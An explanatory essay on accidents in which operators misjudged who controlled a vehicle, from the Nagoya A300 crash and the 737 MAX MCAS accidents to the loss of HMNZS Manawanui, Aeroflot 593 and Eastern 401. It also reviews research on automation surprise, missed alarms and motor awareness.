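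Its main criticism of the design was that two inputs with different objectives could act on pitch at the same time without any warning. An indicator showed the stabiliser's position, and the trim wheels turned as it moved, but both were on the central console, outside the pilots' normal line of sight and hard to see in a dark cockpit. An audible warning of stabiliser movement did not work while an autopilot was engaged. Airbus had originally intended it to sound in automatic flight as well. During certification, the British regulator asked Airbus to reduce the excessive sounding during automatic landings. Airbus instead removed the warning from automatic flight altogether, which left the Nagoya crew without the one sound that might have alerted them to the stabiliser's movement.

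The manual warned that working against the autopilot in these modes could be hazardous. But it also described overpowering the autopilot as protection against a malfunction, without explaining when a pilot should do so. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought pilots could read this as both a recommendation and a prohibition.

The first officer's simulator record had a mark beside an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but the commission could not find out how he had done it. The checklist for the captain's training did not include the exercise, and French and Taiwanese officials said the simulator he had used in Thailand did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

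The fullest published defence came from France's accident investigation bureau, the Bureau Enquêtes Accidents, which took part because the aircraft was designed in France. Its comments, printed with the Japanese report, also convey some of Airbus's views. The bureau argued that every pilot learns to disconnect an automatic system that behaves unexpectedly, and to trim away a heavy load on the column. It said that how heavy the column felt and how far forward it was were clear signs that the aircraft was out of trim. It also cited an emergency procedure that required no diagnosis, in which grasping and turning the trim wheel would have disconnected the autopilot and corrected the stabiliser in one action.

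The bureau thought the warnings to airlines had been adequate. Airbus had sent bulletins and messages and discussed the subject at a 1990 conference in Cairo, which two China Airlines representatives attended. Neither the Finnish nor the German investigators of the earlier incidents had asked for a change to the automatic system. According to the bureau, the French regulator and Airbus had judged that better manuals, extra training and the optional modification were enough. They also thought another alarm would be ineffective, because too many alarms reduce safety.

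Taiwan's representative, who broadly accepted the Japanese findings, pointed out that the extra thrust had already made the column heavier before the stabiliser moved, which hid the first sign of the stabiliser's movement. This weakens the argument about the column, but it can explain only the beginning, since the first officer had cut the thrust by 20:14:31 and the column was still heavy. By then, though, the stabiliser was six seconds from its limit. A simple remedy existed, as the French bureau said, but the crew had less than 20 seconds to recognise the need for it before the aircraft was badly out of trim.

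The disagreement was smaller in practice than the comments suggest. In June 1994 the French bureau had itself recommended that Airbus modify the aircraft so that a pilot who overrode the autopilot would disconnect it. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a later account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the assumption behind the original design, that crews would not keep moving the controls for long while the automatic system was on. The crews of 1985, 1989 and 1991 had all kept moving the controls while it was on.

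### A system that trimmed by itself

Some 25 years later, two Boeing 737 MAX crews had to fight the stabiliser even though their autopilots were off. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift that made the column feel too light as the nose rose, which certification rules do not allow. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that tilted the stabiliser nose-down in this condition. It operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps up.

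Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described how MCAS worked in its 2019 report on the first accident. MCAS used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which are small vanes on the sides of the nose. When that sensor showed a high enough angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at 0.27° a second, which took a little over nine seconds. Boeing had first planned a limit of about 0.6°, for manoeuvres at high speed. It raised the limit when it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect.

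A pilot could stop the movement at once, or reverse it, with the trim switch on the column. But using the switch also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS could move the stabiliser again, by up to another 2.5°. This seldom mattered with a working sensor, because lowering the nose reduced the angle until it no longer triggered MCAS. But a sensor that read far too high could keep triggering MCAS however low the nose went.

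Unless the pilot completely undid each MCAS movement, the nose-down trim accumulated. A pilot who trimmed back 1° after every activation of 2.5° would leave the stabiliser 1.5° further nose-down each cycle, or 4.5° after three cycles. At Nagoya, the autopilot moved the stabiliser because the aircraft was not climbing as required, so pushing harder prolonged the movement. MCAS had no target for the flight path, and the pilots' pull did not affect whether it activated. A brief correction with the trim switch could make matters worse by starting a new cycle.

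Pulling the column back failed for two reasons. The stabiliser was more powerful than the elevator, as on the A300. Boeing had also bypassed a switch that, on earlier 737s, stopped nose-down trim when the pilot pulled back. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up towards a stall, and the switch would have stopped it.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it before the airline installed it. From liftoff, the error set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree.

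MCAS began to act once the crew had retracted the flaps. It stopped when they extended them again, and resumed when they retracted them a second time. For several minutes the captain countered each movement with his trim switch and kept the aircraft under control, while the first officer looked through the checklists for a fault in the speed readings. MCAS acted more than 20 times. Shortly before the end of the flight, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter, so the stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle until the elevator could no longer hold the nose up.

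Neither man could have known that MCAS existed, because the pilots' manual did not describe it and their training for the MAX had not covered it. A US congressional committee later reported that Boeing had got the FAA to agree to leave it out of the manual. Boeing reasoned that pilots would rarely encounter MCAS and that, if it failed, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they had a checklist. That checklist ended by having them disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches on the central console.

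The evening before the accident, another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft. They knew no more about MCAS than the accident crew did, but a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim. He switched it on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. His log entry mentioned the speed and altitude disagreements but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn how he had dealt with the problem.

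The Indonesian committee listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the lack of information for pilots and Boeing's assumptions about how crews would react. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an unwanted movement and counter it within seconds. The committee noted that these assumptions followed accepted industry guidance but turned out to be wrong. It also criticised the crew's communication and handling of the checklists. Pilots had practised for a runaway stabiliser that moved continuously, but this one stopped whenever the captain trimmed and moved again later, amid a stall warning and false speed readings that had already begun.

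### Ethiopian 302

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual the next day. The bulletin described repeated nose-down trim that could last up to ten seconds at a time and restart five seconds after a pilot released the trim switch. Boeing told crews to use the runaway stabiliser checklist and mentioned that they could relieve the load on the column with electric trim before operating the cutout switches. Boeing did not name MCAS in the bulletin, but did so in a separate message a few days later.

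On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The left sensor showed about 75°, while the right showed about 15°. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published the recorded data in its preliminary report a month later. Each unit on the trim scale is one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down.

At 08:40:00 local time, after the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain briefly trimmed it back to 2.4. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS acted again and moved it to 0.4. A longer press on the trim switch brought it back to 2.3. The first officer then called for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The next MCAS command produced no movement.

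The crew had identified the right system about 40 seconds after it first moved the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still more than two degrees from its original position, and the cutout switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they could move the stabiliser only with the hand-turned wheel. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was accelerating past its maximum operating speed, which increased the air loads on the tail and made the wheel harder to turn. The first officer tried the wheel and said it did not work.

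About half a minute before the crash, two short electric trim inputs moved the stabiliser up to 2.3 units, which was possible only if someone had restored the power. Five seconds later, MCAS moved it down to 1.0. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had issued four commands, three of which moved the stabiliser.

The argument over the cause resembled the one after Nagoya. In its final report in 2022, the Ethiopian bureau named the repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that these inputs were part of the cause, but maintained that the crew could have recovered with the procedures available at the time. It said the report should have examined the crew's performance more fully, including their control of thrust and limited use of electric trim. The recorded data support part of this criticism, because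 pressing the electric trim switch for longer before the cutout would have left much less to correct with the manual trim wheel. The data also show how much the procedure depended on timing. The sentence about relieving the load first was a note in the bulletin, and the crew had to remember it with the stick shaker running.

### What Boeing changed

The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Most of the changes correspond to a particular step in the two accidents.

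| Change | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ too much | Activation by one faulty sensor |
| MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high | The new cycle after each use of the trim switch |
| MCAS can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column | The loss of enough elevator to hold the nose up |
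| The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands | Unwanted trim caused by a fault in one computer |
| Pilots receive a description of MCAS, simulator training and revised checklists | Ignorance of the system and uncertainty about the remedy |

The third change matters most if the others fail, because the pilot can keep control by pulling the column even if the software doesn't recognise a false reading and the pilot doesn't recognise MCAS. Airbus's modification disconnected the autopilot when the pilot pushed hard, treating the push as a decision to take over. MCAS is meant to operate when a pilot is pulling hard, so Boeing could not simply copy that rule and instead limited how much MCAS could do. Regulators later wrote more general requirements for what should happen when a pilot overrides an automatic system.

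### What the crews knew

The pilots at Nagoya knew that their aircraft had an autopilot, and the captain knew that go-around mode was active. They apparently did not realise that the autopilot could lose control of the elevator while still controlling the stabiliser. They thought of it as a single machine that was either flying or not, so when the first officer switched it off, he had no obvious reason to look for changes it had left in place. The Lion Air crew lacked more basic information. They could see the trim wheels turning and feel the column getting heavier, but nobody had told them that the aircraft had a function that would do this. The Ethiopian crew flew after the bulletin was issued, and their call for the cutout switches suggests that they recognised the situation it described.

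The outcome depended on more than whether the pilots knew about the system. The Lion Air crew of the previous evening had never heard of MCAS and landed safely, while the Ethiopian crew had the bulletin's information and crashed. The comparison is loose, because the earlier crew had an extra pilot and did not have to turn the trim wheel at such extreme airspeed. It also mattered whether the pilots could undo the trim that the automatic system had applied. The first officer at Nagoya switched the autopilots off but left the stabiliser at its limit. On the Ethiopian flight, the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the quickest way to move the stabiliser back.

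## How can control stay with the machine, or leave it, without anyone noticing?

The pilots at Nagoya and on the 737 MAX flights could still move the elevator, even though the stabiliser eventually overpowered it. But on some ships and aircraft, a person's controls have no effect while the autopilot is on, and someone who has forgotten it is on is likely to think that something has broken. People can also make the opposite mistake and believe the autopilot still has full control after they have taken over part of it by pressing on a wheel or column.

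### The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*

On the evening of 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. Its two azimuth thrusters, propeller units near the stern that swivel to push in any direction, steered the ship, drove it forward and slowed it down.

The officer of the watch could operate the thrusters with levers on the bridge, which the navy calls having the ship "in hand". Or the autopilot could control the thrusters to hold a set heading, and the levers then could not change the ship's course. The crew often switched between these modes. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, whose final report appeared in April 2025, identified four changes in the nine minutes before the crew forgot the last one.

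At 18:11 the ship turned to a heading of 340°, towards a reef. The officer planned to turn right again, onto an easterly course, before reaching the reef. The Court used the voyage data recorder, which stores bridge sound and control data, to reconstruct what happened next.

| Local time | Action on the bridge | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 (approx.) | Someone engages the autopilot | Holds 340° |
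| 18:14:47 | Officer orders both thrusters to turn the ship right | Thrusters do not follow, and she stays on 340° |
| 18:15:53 | Officer increases the ordered angle to 90° and power to about 75% | Stays on 340° |
| 18:16:43 | Officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power | Thruster angles clearly differ from the order |
| 18:17:00 | Officer increases power to 100% | Both thrusters still push ahead |
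| 18:17:59 | The captain, now on the bridge, tells him to turn instead | Strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Someone disengages the autopilot | Thrusters respond again within about 20 seconds |

The ship had been moving at about 6 knots before the attempted turn. Her acceleration suggests that the autopilot mode let the officer's orders for more power take effect but not his orders for a new direction. He believed he had full power astern, but the thrusters were still pointing ahead, so each increase in power drove the ship faster towards the reef.

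After the first impact the ship travelled another 365 metres, hitting the bottom repeatedly, before it stuck fast. The crew could not free it, even after they regained control of the thrusters. Everyone abandoned ship that evening, and it caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

### Why it looked like a broken thruster

At 18:15:57 the officer reported "no steering to starboard". A thruster that had stopped accepting orders would have produced the same symptom. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and at 18:13:36, about a minute before the first order that had no effect, the officer and his supervisor had been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns. The Court did not say that either led to the diagnosis, but both could have made a breakdown easier to imagine than a forgotten mode.

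The bridge crew then responded as they would to a mechanical failure. They called for the bow thrusters and the anchors, and the officer shut down the engines. After the grounding, someone selected the backup controls for both main thrusters and reported no response. The lack of response probably made a fault seem even more likely, although the autopilot was still engaged.

Evidence on board showed that the autopilot was steering. A photograph of the bridge published by gCaptain, a maritime news site, shows an autopilot button as well as the thruster controls. The thrusters' movements also showed which mode was on. Under manual control, both thrusters swivelled to manoeuvre the ship, while on autopilot the port thruster stayed in line with the hull and the starboard one made the steering corrections. The Court used this difference to work out when the mode had changed. Anyone watching the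 actual thruster angles that evening could have done the same if they knew what the pattern meant.

The crew could have regained control without diagnosing the problem correctly. The ship's emergency cards for a thruster control failure gave two steps, switching from autopilot to manual control and, if that failed, taking all thrust off the affected unit. The first step would have restored the officer's steering, and the second would at least have stopped the thrusters from driving the ship ahead. He reported the loss of steering two minutes before the ship struck, but nobody followed the cards. The crew kept working on the supposed failure for almost ten minutes after the impact, until someone asked about taking the ship out of "auto". Seconds later a voice on the bridge said, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

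The Court heard competing evidence about the cause, including testimony on whether machinery had failed, and found no evidence of a power loss or of a steering or control failure. The strongest support for that conclusion is that thruster control returned without a repair as soon as the autopilot was off. The ship had been pounding on a reef for ten minutes by then, which makes it even less likely that a broken control happened to recover at that moment.

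### What the Court said about training, and what followed

The Court named three direct causes: the heading towards land, the loss of awareness that the autopilot was on, and the mistaken diagnosis together with the failure to follow the card. It also listed twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision and haste. The officer told the Court that a question from the supervisor had distracted him. The Court thought the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have chosen a better time to ask it, given how close they were to danger.

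The navy required officers to hold a certificate showing that they understood the particular ship's systems and handling. The officer of the watch held one, but the Court concluded that he was not eligible for it because he had not completed the necessary courses. The supervisor had no certificate and had not completed all of his training on azimuth thrusters. The captain lacked the certificate she needed for command. The ship had no authoritative training framework, so what the officers had been taught varied.

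The crew had also planned to practise engineering emergencies that morning, but did not hold the drills because the ship was too close to the reef. That was a sensible reason to postpone them, but it meant the crew surveyed beside the reef without the practice.

The Court's recommendations covered matters such as training, risk management and survey planning. None called for changing how a bridge shows that the autopilot is on, or for a control that disengages the autopilot when an officer's orders depart sharply from it. The Chief of Navy accepted all the recommendations on 1 April 2025, in a minute later released as the New Zealand Defence Force's *Assembling Authority Comments* (2026).

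Three officers now face a court martial. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026) announced the charges on 2 March 2026, before a trial date had been set. According to Newstalk ZB's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026), prosecutors allege that the officer of the watch negligently caused the loss, in part by failing to disengage the autopilot in time. They accuse his supervisor of failing to supervise him properly, and the captain of being absent from the bridge near a known reef and failing to ensure a proper plan for the survey's risks. None of the three had entered a plea yet, and the captain's lawyer indicated that the captain would defend the charges. A court martial must decide whether individuals were negligent, which the Court of Inquiry had no power to do.

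### Aeroflot 593: a boy at the wheel

Unlike the person on the *Manawanui*, who had less control than he thought, the people in the cockpit of Aeroflot Flight 593 had more control than they realized. The Airbus A310 was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong in March 1994, and the captain had let his teenage son sit in his seat and hold the control wheel while the autopilot flew. The captain turned the aircraft with the autopilot's heading selector so that the boy would seem to be steering, then returned the autopilot to its programmed route.

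The boy and the co-pilot, each holding a wheel, applied force against the autopilot for about 30 seconds. This disconnected the autopilot's actuator from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. The autopilot stayed engaged and kept controlling the aircraft's height. This is partial disengagement, in which an automated system stops commanding one axis but still commands another.

The official Russian investigation found that the A310 gave no warning that the actuator had disconnected. This was a hidden transition, a change of mode that the operator is not told about. The crew may not have known that the actuator could disconnect, because their manual and training did not explain it adequately. The co-pilot might have felt the difference in his wheel, but the forces were small and he could have attributed any change to the boy.

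A slight further movement of the wheel then started a roll to the right. With the autopilot disconnected from the ailerons, nothing corrected it, and the boy was the first to remark that the aircraft was turning. The pilots tried to work out why. A person had started the turn by accident, but they thought the autopilot was entering a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft fly while they wait.

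Meanwhile the autopilot was still trying to hold altitude, which becomes harder as an aircraft banks. In a level turn, the wings have to produce this much lift:

lift = weight ÷ cos(bank angle)

To hold altitude, an aircraft needs lift equal to 1.4 times its weight at 45° of bank and twice its weight at 60°. To get the extra lift, the autopilot raised the nose, which increased the angle of attack and brought the wings closer to a stall. Losing the autopilot's control of roll was more dangerous because it still controlled pitch. The aircraft began to shake, the co-pilot's force on the column disconnected the autopilot in pitch as well, and the aircraft stalled and spun. All 75 people on board died.

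The investigators' first listed cause was the captain's decision to let his son intervene in the flying. They also criticised how the co-pilot handled the upset. The design problem remains, because a qualified pilot resting his hands heavily on the wheel could have disconnected the same actuator with the same lack of warning.

### Eastern 401: a nudge on the column

The evidence about how control shifted is less certain for Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of this Lockheed L-1011 broke off an approach to Miami because the light that would confirm the nose wheel was down had not come on. They levelled off at 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that height, and turned their attention to the light.

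The autopilot had a function called control wheel steering, which let a pilot change the aircraft's attitude with light pressure on the column and held the new attitude when he let go. Enough pressure on the column released altitude hold and left the autopilot engaged in control wheel steering, so it no longer maintained a set altitude.

In its 1973 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board described a small vertical jolt of 0.04 g that the flight recorder registered 288 seconds before impact. A descent of 200 feet a minute followed. At around that time the captain told the flight engineer to go below and inspect the nose wheel, and he may have bumped the column as he turned to speak. Nobody could confirm this because the recorder did not register what caused the jolt, but the explanation fits the timing and the design of the autopilot.

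The investigators also found that altitude hold released at a force of 15 pounds (6.8 kilograms) on the captain's side of the system and 20 pounds (9.1 kilograms) on the first officer's. A push between those values could have removed the altitude-hold indication from the captain's panel while leaving it on the first officer's. If that happened, the first officer, who was flying, had a panel that wrongly showed the autopilot was still holding the aircraft's height.

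The aircraft lost only about 100 feet at first, and the later descent also began gently. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude, but neither pilot mentioned it. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. The Board gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. It added that the crew were unaware of how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering.

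On both aircraft, part of the automatic control disengaged when a person applied force. This design can protect a pilot who needs to take over. But nobody in either cockpit meant to take over, and neither crew started doing the task the autopilot had stopped doing.

### Control at another person's console

On the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, by contrast, control moved between two people, and no autopilot opposed them. Early on 21 August 2017, in busy waters near Singapore, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed. He ordered a second sailor at the neighbouring console to take over the speed. While making this change, the crew unknowingly transferred the steering to that console too.

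The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to keep the ship straight. When control moved, his wheel stopped working and he reported a loss of steering. The rudder returned to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. The second sailor, told to slow down, reduced power on only the left propeller because he wrongly thought the two throttles were linked. That turned the ship further left, into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, killing ten sailors.

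The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident mainly to poor oversight by the US Navy, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. It also criticised the crew's choice of a backup steering mode that let one console take control without confirmation from the other. The ferry *Aratere* had nearly the reverse arrangement, in which the system blocked a transfer of control unless certain conditions were met. Both arrangements left someone turning a wheel that had no effect.

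### Finding out why a command has no effect

A person whose command has no visible effect may have a broken actuator, a control that is locked out, or a working control whose effect another controller is cancelling. All three explain the observation equally well, so the observation cannot help him choose between them. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

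new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ probability of the evidence under B)

Suppose an officer initially thinks a broken thruster is three times as likely as a forgotten autopilot. Either would make his lever useless, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds remain 3 to 1. Pushing the lever further gives the same result, so he can repeat the order ten times and become more alarmed without learning anything about the cause.

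The *Manawanui*'s steady heading was more informative, because she held 340° in a rough sea and a wind of 20 to 25 knots. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship with a broken thruster would hold its heading this well one time in ten, and a ship on autopilot almost every time. The odds of a broken thruster then fall from 3:1 to about 0.3:1, which makes the autopilot the more likely explanation. The true figures depend on the ship, but a vehicle that resists disturbances as well as commands probably has something steering it.

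A deliberate test is quicker than this reasoning. The person can first compare the command with the effector's position. If the rudder or elevator has moved as ordered but the vehicle has not responded, the control works, and he should look for another effector or an outside force that is cancelling it. At Nagoya that meant looking at the trim wheel. If the effector has not moved, he can select manual control at his own station and repeat the command. A response shows he was locked out. If there is still none, a fault becomes more likely.

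| Accident | What the crew believed | Quick test | Result that would have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manawanui* | The thruster controls had failed | Switch off the autopilot and repeat the order | The thrusters follow |
| *John S. McCain* | The steering had failed | Take control at the helm and turn the wheel | The rudder follows |
| Aeroflot 593 | The autopilot was flying the turn | Release the wheels and select a new heading, while the bank is still small | The bank does not change as it should |
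| Eastern 401 | The autopilot was holding 2,000 feet | Compare the altimeter with the selected altitude | The aircraft is too low |

The test would also have fixed the problem on the two ships, but on the A310 it would only have revealed it. Once the A310 was banking steeply, there was no time for the test, and it was safer to disconnect the autopilot completely and level the wings by hand.

Switching to manual is a reliable test only if the switch does what the person expects. On the *Aratere*, if the crew had pressed the takeover button and nothing had happened, this would have suggested a fault, although the system was following its transfer rule. At Nagoya, the stabiliser stayed at its limit after the autopilots were off. A crew therefore needs to know in advance how to recognise a successful transfer and which of the machine's settings may remain afterwards.

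The two aircraft crews had less to alert them than the officer on the *Manawanui*, who knew within about a minute that something was wrong because he was trying to turn and could not. The pilots of Eastern 401 were not trying to change altitude, so none of their commands failed. Only a routine look at the altimeter could have given them a reason to start testing.

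## Why do people fail to notice that a machine is acting?

An altimeter and a warning chime both indicated that Eastern 401 was descending, but the crew noticed neither. Often people can see, hear or feel signs that a machine is acting, or has stopped acting, but they miss these signs or attribute them to something else. Psychologists have studied how this happens, mostly using simulators and simple laboratory tasks.

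### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. It usually follows a loss of mode awareness, the ability to keep track of a system's modes and anticipate how it will behave. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had considerable experience flying the type, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor in the other seat. The researchers built tasks, failures and questions into the flight to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation.

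The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, drives the thrust levers forward early in the take-off roll. Above 64 knots it stops moving them, and the pilot can move them freely. A pilot who abandons the take-off at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back, or it will push them forward again. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how he would abandon it at 40 knots. Sixteen left out the disconnection, and only three of those realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four who got it right, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

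The pilots described this procedure without carrying it out, so the result measures what they knew. In practice, some might have felt the levers move and held them back, and two said they would do so "just in case". Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the movement would be ready for it.

In flight, eight pilots engaged the automatic approach mode without first selecting the lower altitude the system required, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Seven pilots forgot at least once to engage a mode that would act on a new target they had entered. Sarter and Woods contrast this with talking to a colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be reached.

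The researchers cut the glide-slope signal at about 3,000 feet on the final approach, which removed the glide-slope indication and the steering bars from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely. They attribute them to the fact that the only cue was the disappearance of these symbols, which is a poor way to show that something has gone wrong.

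Pilots can't watch the mode indications all the time, so they have to know when a change is due and look then. Only one of the 20 pilots could predict the whole sequence of indications for the take-off roll, and only five knew when go-around mode would become available during a landing. Sarter and Woods attribute such gaps to a faulty understanding of the system and to indications that are hard to interpret. Poor indications also keep pilots from discovering their own misunderstandings (one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this"), as does sticking to a few familiar methods.

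In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, Sarter and Woods argue that the modes that make modern systems flexible also give operators more to learn and monitor. Early systems changed mode only when an operator told them to. Later ones also change when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, or to protect it from an unsafe state, and one input can have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. In their reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. At any other time this would only have changed the target, but at that moment it also selected a descent with the engines at idle. He had no reason to expect a mode change, so he probably did not check for one, and the crew discovered it only ten seconds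 before impact.

### Alarms that people do not hear

People concentrating on a hard visual task can fail to hear an audible sound, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. They can therefore miss an alarm meant to help someone who isn't looking at the right display.

In *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, Labedan, Dehais and colleagues had 14 pilots land in a flight simulator with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. A landing gear alarm sounded at the same time as the windshear. Eight pilots did not mention the alarm when questioned afterwards. Seven of those eight had also failed to abandon the landing, so they had probably not just forgotten the alarm by the interview.

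*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, by Dehais and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that included the comparison this one lacked. In it, 28 private and other non-airline pilots landed twice, once in windshear and once in calm conditions, and the alarm sounded both times. Everyone noticed it in the calm landing, but in windshear 11 pilots (39%) neither reported it nor reacted appropriately. Pilots who had already heard the alarm in calm conditions were more likely to notice it in windshear (79%) than those who met the windshear first (36%), according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014).

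Investigators have often assumed that pilots hear such alarms and ignore them. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes two possible reasons. Pilots may distrust a system that has given many false alarms, or the noise may be so stressful that their first reaction is to silence it. Both probably happen. The calm landings show that the pilots could hear this alarm and knew how to respond, but a pilot struggling with windshear might still have heard it and put off responding.

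Brain recordings provide some evidence that pilots who miss an alarm have not decided to ignore it. In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018) used electrodes to record the brain activity of 13 pilots flying a real light aircraft. An instructor kept them busy with diversions, simulated engine failures and low circuits. Over about an hour, the pilots were each played some 900 short chirps and had to press a button when they heard the type that served as an alarm, which made up a fifth of the total. They detected 62% of the alarms on average, with individual rates ranging from 35% to 84%. When they missed one, the timing of the brain's response was less consistent from about 120 milliseconds after the sound began, which is probably too early for a considered decision to ignore it.

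The 62% detection rate is probably too low for pilots in general, because the researchers left out some participants who had missed too few alarms to analyse. The chirps also had no meaning for the flight, unlike a landing-gear warning. Some pilots were poor judges of how much they had missed. Their estimates of their own detection rates were off by 13 percentage points on average, and one was off by 41.

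Researchers do not agree about which kind of load causes the deafness. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people reported an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, and only seven did during a task with more to look at. Murphy and colleagues then found no such effect in four experiments that used only sounds. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* (2025) attributes the cockpit results to a limit on central mental resources, which a difficult decision could use up as easily as a crowded screen. In either case, an alarm that signals a conflict with an autopilot will tend to sound when the pilot is already busy with an aircraft that is not responding as it should.

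### Correcting a disturbance without knowing it

People can counteract an outside influence on their own movement without noticing, even when they have nothing else to do. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) asked 13 people to draw straight lines away from themselves on a graphic tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer turned the visible line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so participants had to move the hand by the same angle in the opposite direction to make the line look straight.

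The participants did this consistently, but when asked which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed from straight ahead. Nine of the 13 even named the wrong side. In a second session they drew the direction with their eyes closed and were still inaccurate, so their errors did not come only from difficulty putting the direction into words.

Over a line 20 centimetres long, a ten-degree deviation takes the hand about 3.5 centimetres off course. The participants were trying to draw a straight line and saw one, so nothing in the result indicated that their hand had done anything unusual.

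Other experiments have used different movements and larger angles. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* reports that people following a moving target did not distinguish a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although their movements changed. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walked towards a goal while a virtual-reality display showed their path rotated by up to 30 degrees. Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026) compared steering a cursor with a joystick and steering it by leaning the whole body in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*. The last two papers calculated a threshold, the angle at which participants were equally likely to accept or reject the displayed movement as their own.

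| Movement | Average threshold | With a second task |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 14.7° | 16.7° |
| Joystick | 26.8° | 22.9° |
| Leaning | 22.0° | 20.6° |

Thresholds varied widely between people, especially with the joystick. A second task seemed to make walkers slightly less sensitive and the others slightly more, but neither change was statistically reliable, so it is unclear whether being busy dulls this kind of awareness as it dulls hearing. Fasola and colleagues found clearer evidence that people noticed fewer deviations when the correction they had to make helped them reach the target, so an influence that makes the task easier may be particularly hard to detect.

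A person can counteract a machine's steady action on a shared control without noticing it. A driver watches the lane and turns the wheel until the car is where she wants it. If a motor slowly adds torque in one direction, she can apply the opposite torque and keep the car in the middle of the lane. She is monitoring the car's position, which remains correct, so she may not notice her growing effort until she tires or lets go.

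The comparison is limited because these experiments altered what people saw, whereas a motor pushes on the hand. People can easily feel a strong or sudden push, but they can still mistake its source, as the first officer at Nagoya seems to have done.

### The feeling of having caused a movement

Psychologists call the feeling of having caused a movement, or its result, the sense of agency. It can be wrong because it depends partly on expectation and timing. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) summarizes the general finding that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control of something they largely caused. The crew of Aeroflot 593 made the second kind of mistake when they blamed the autopilot for their turn.

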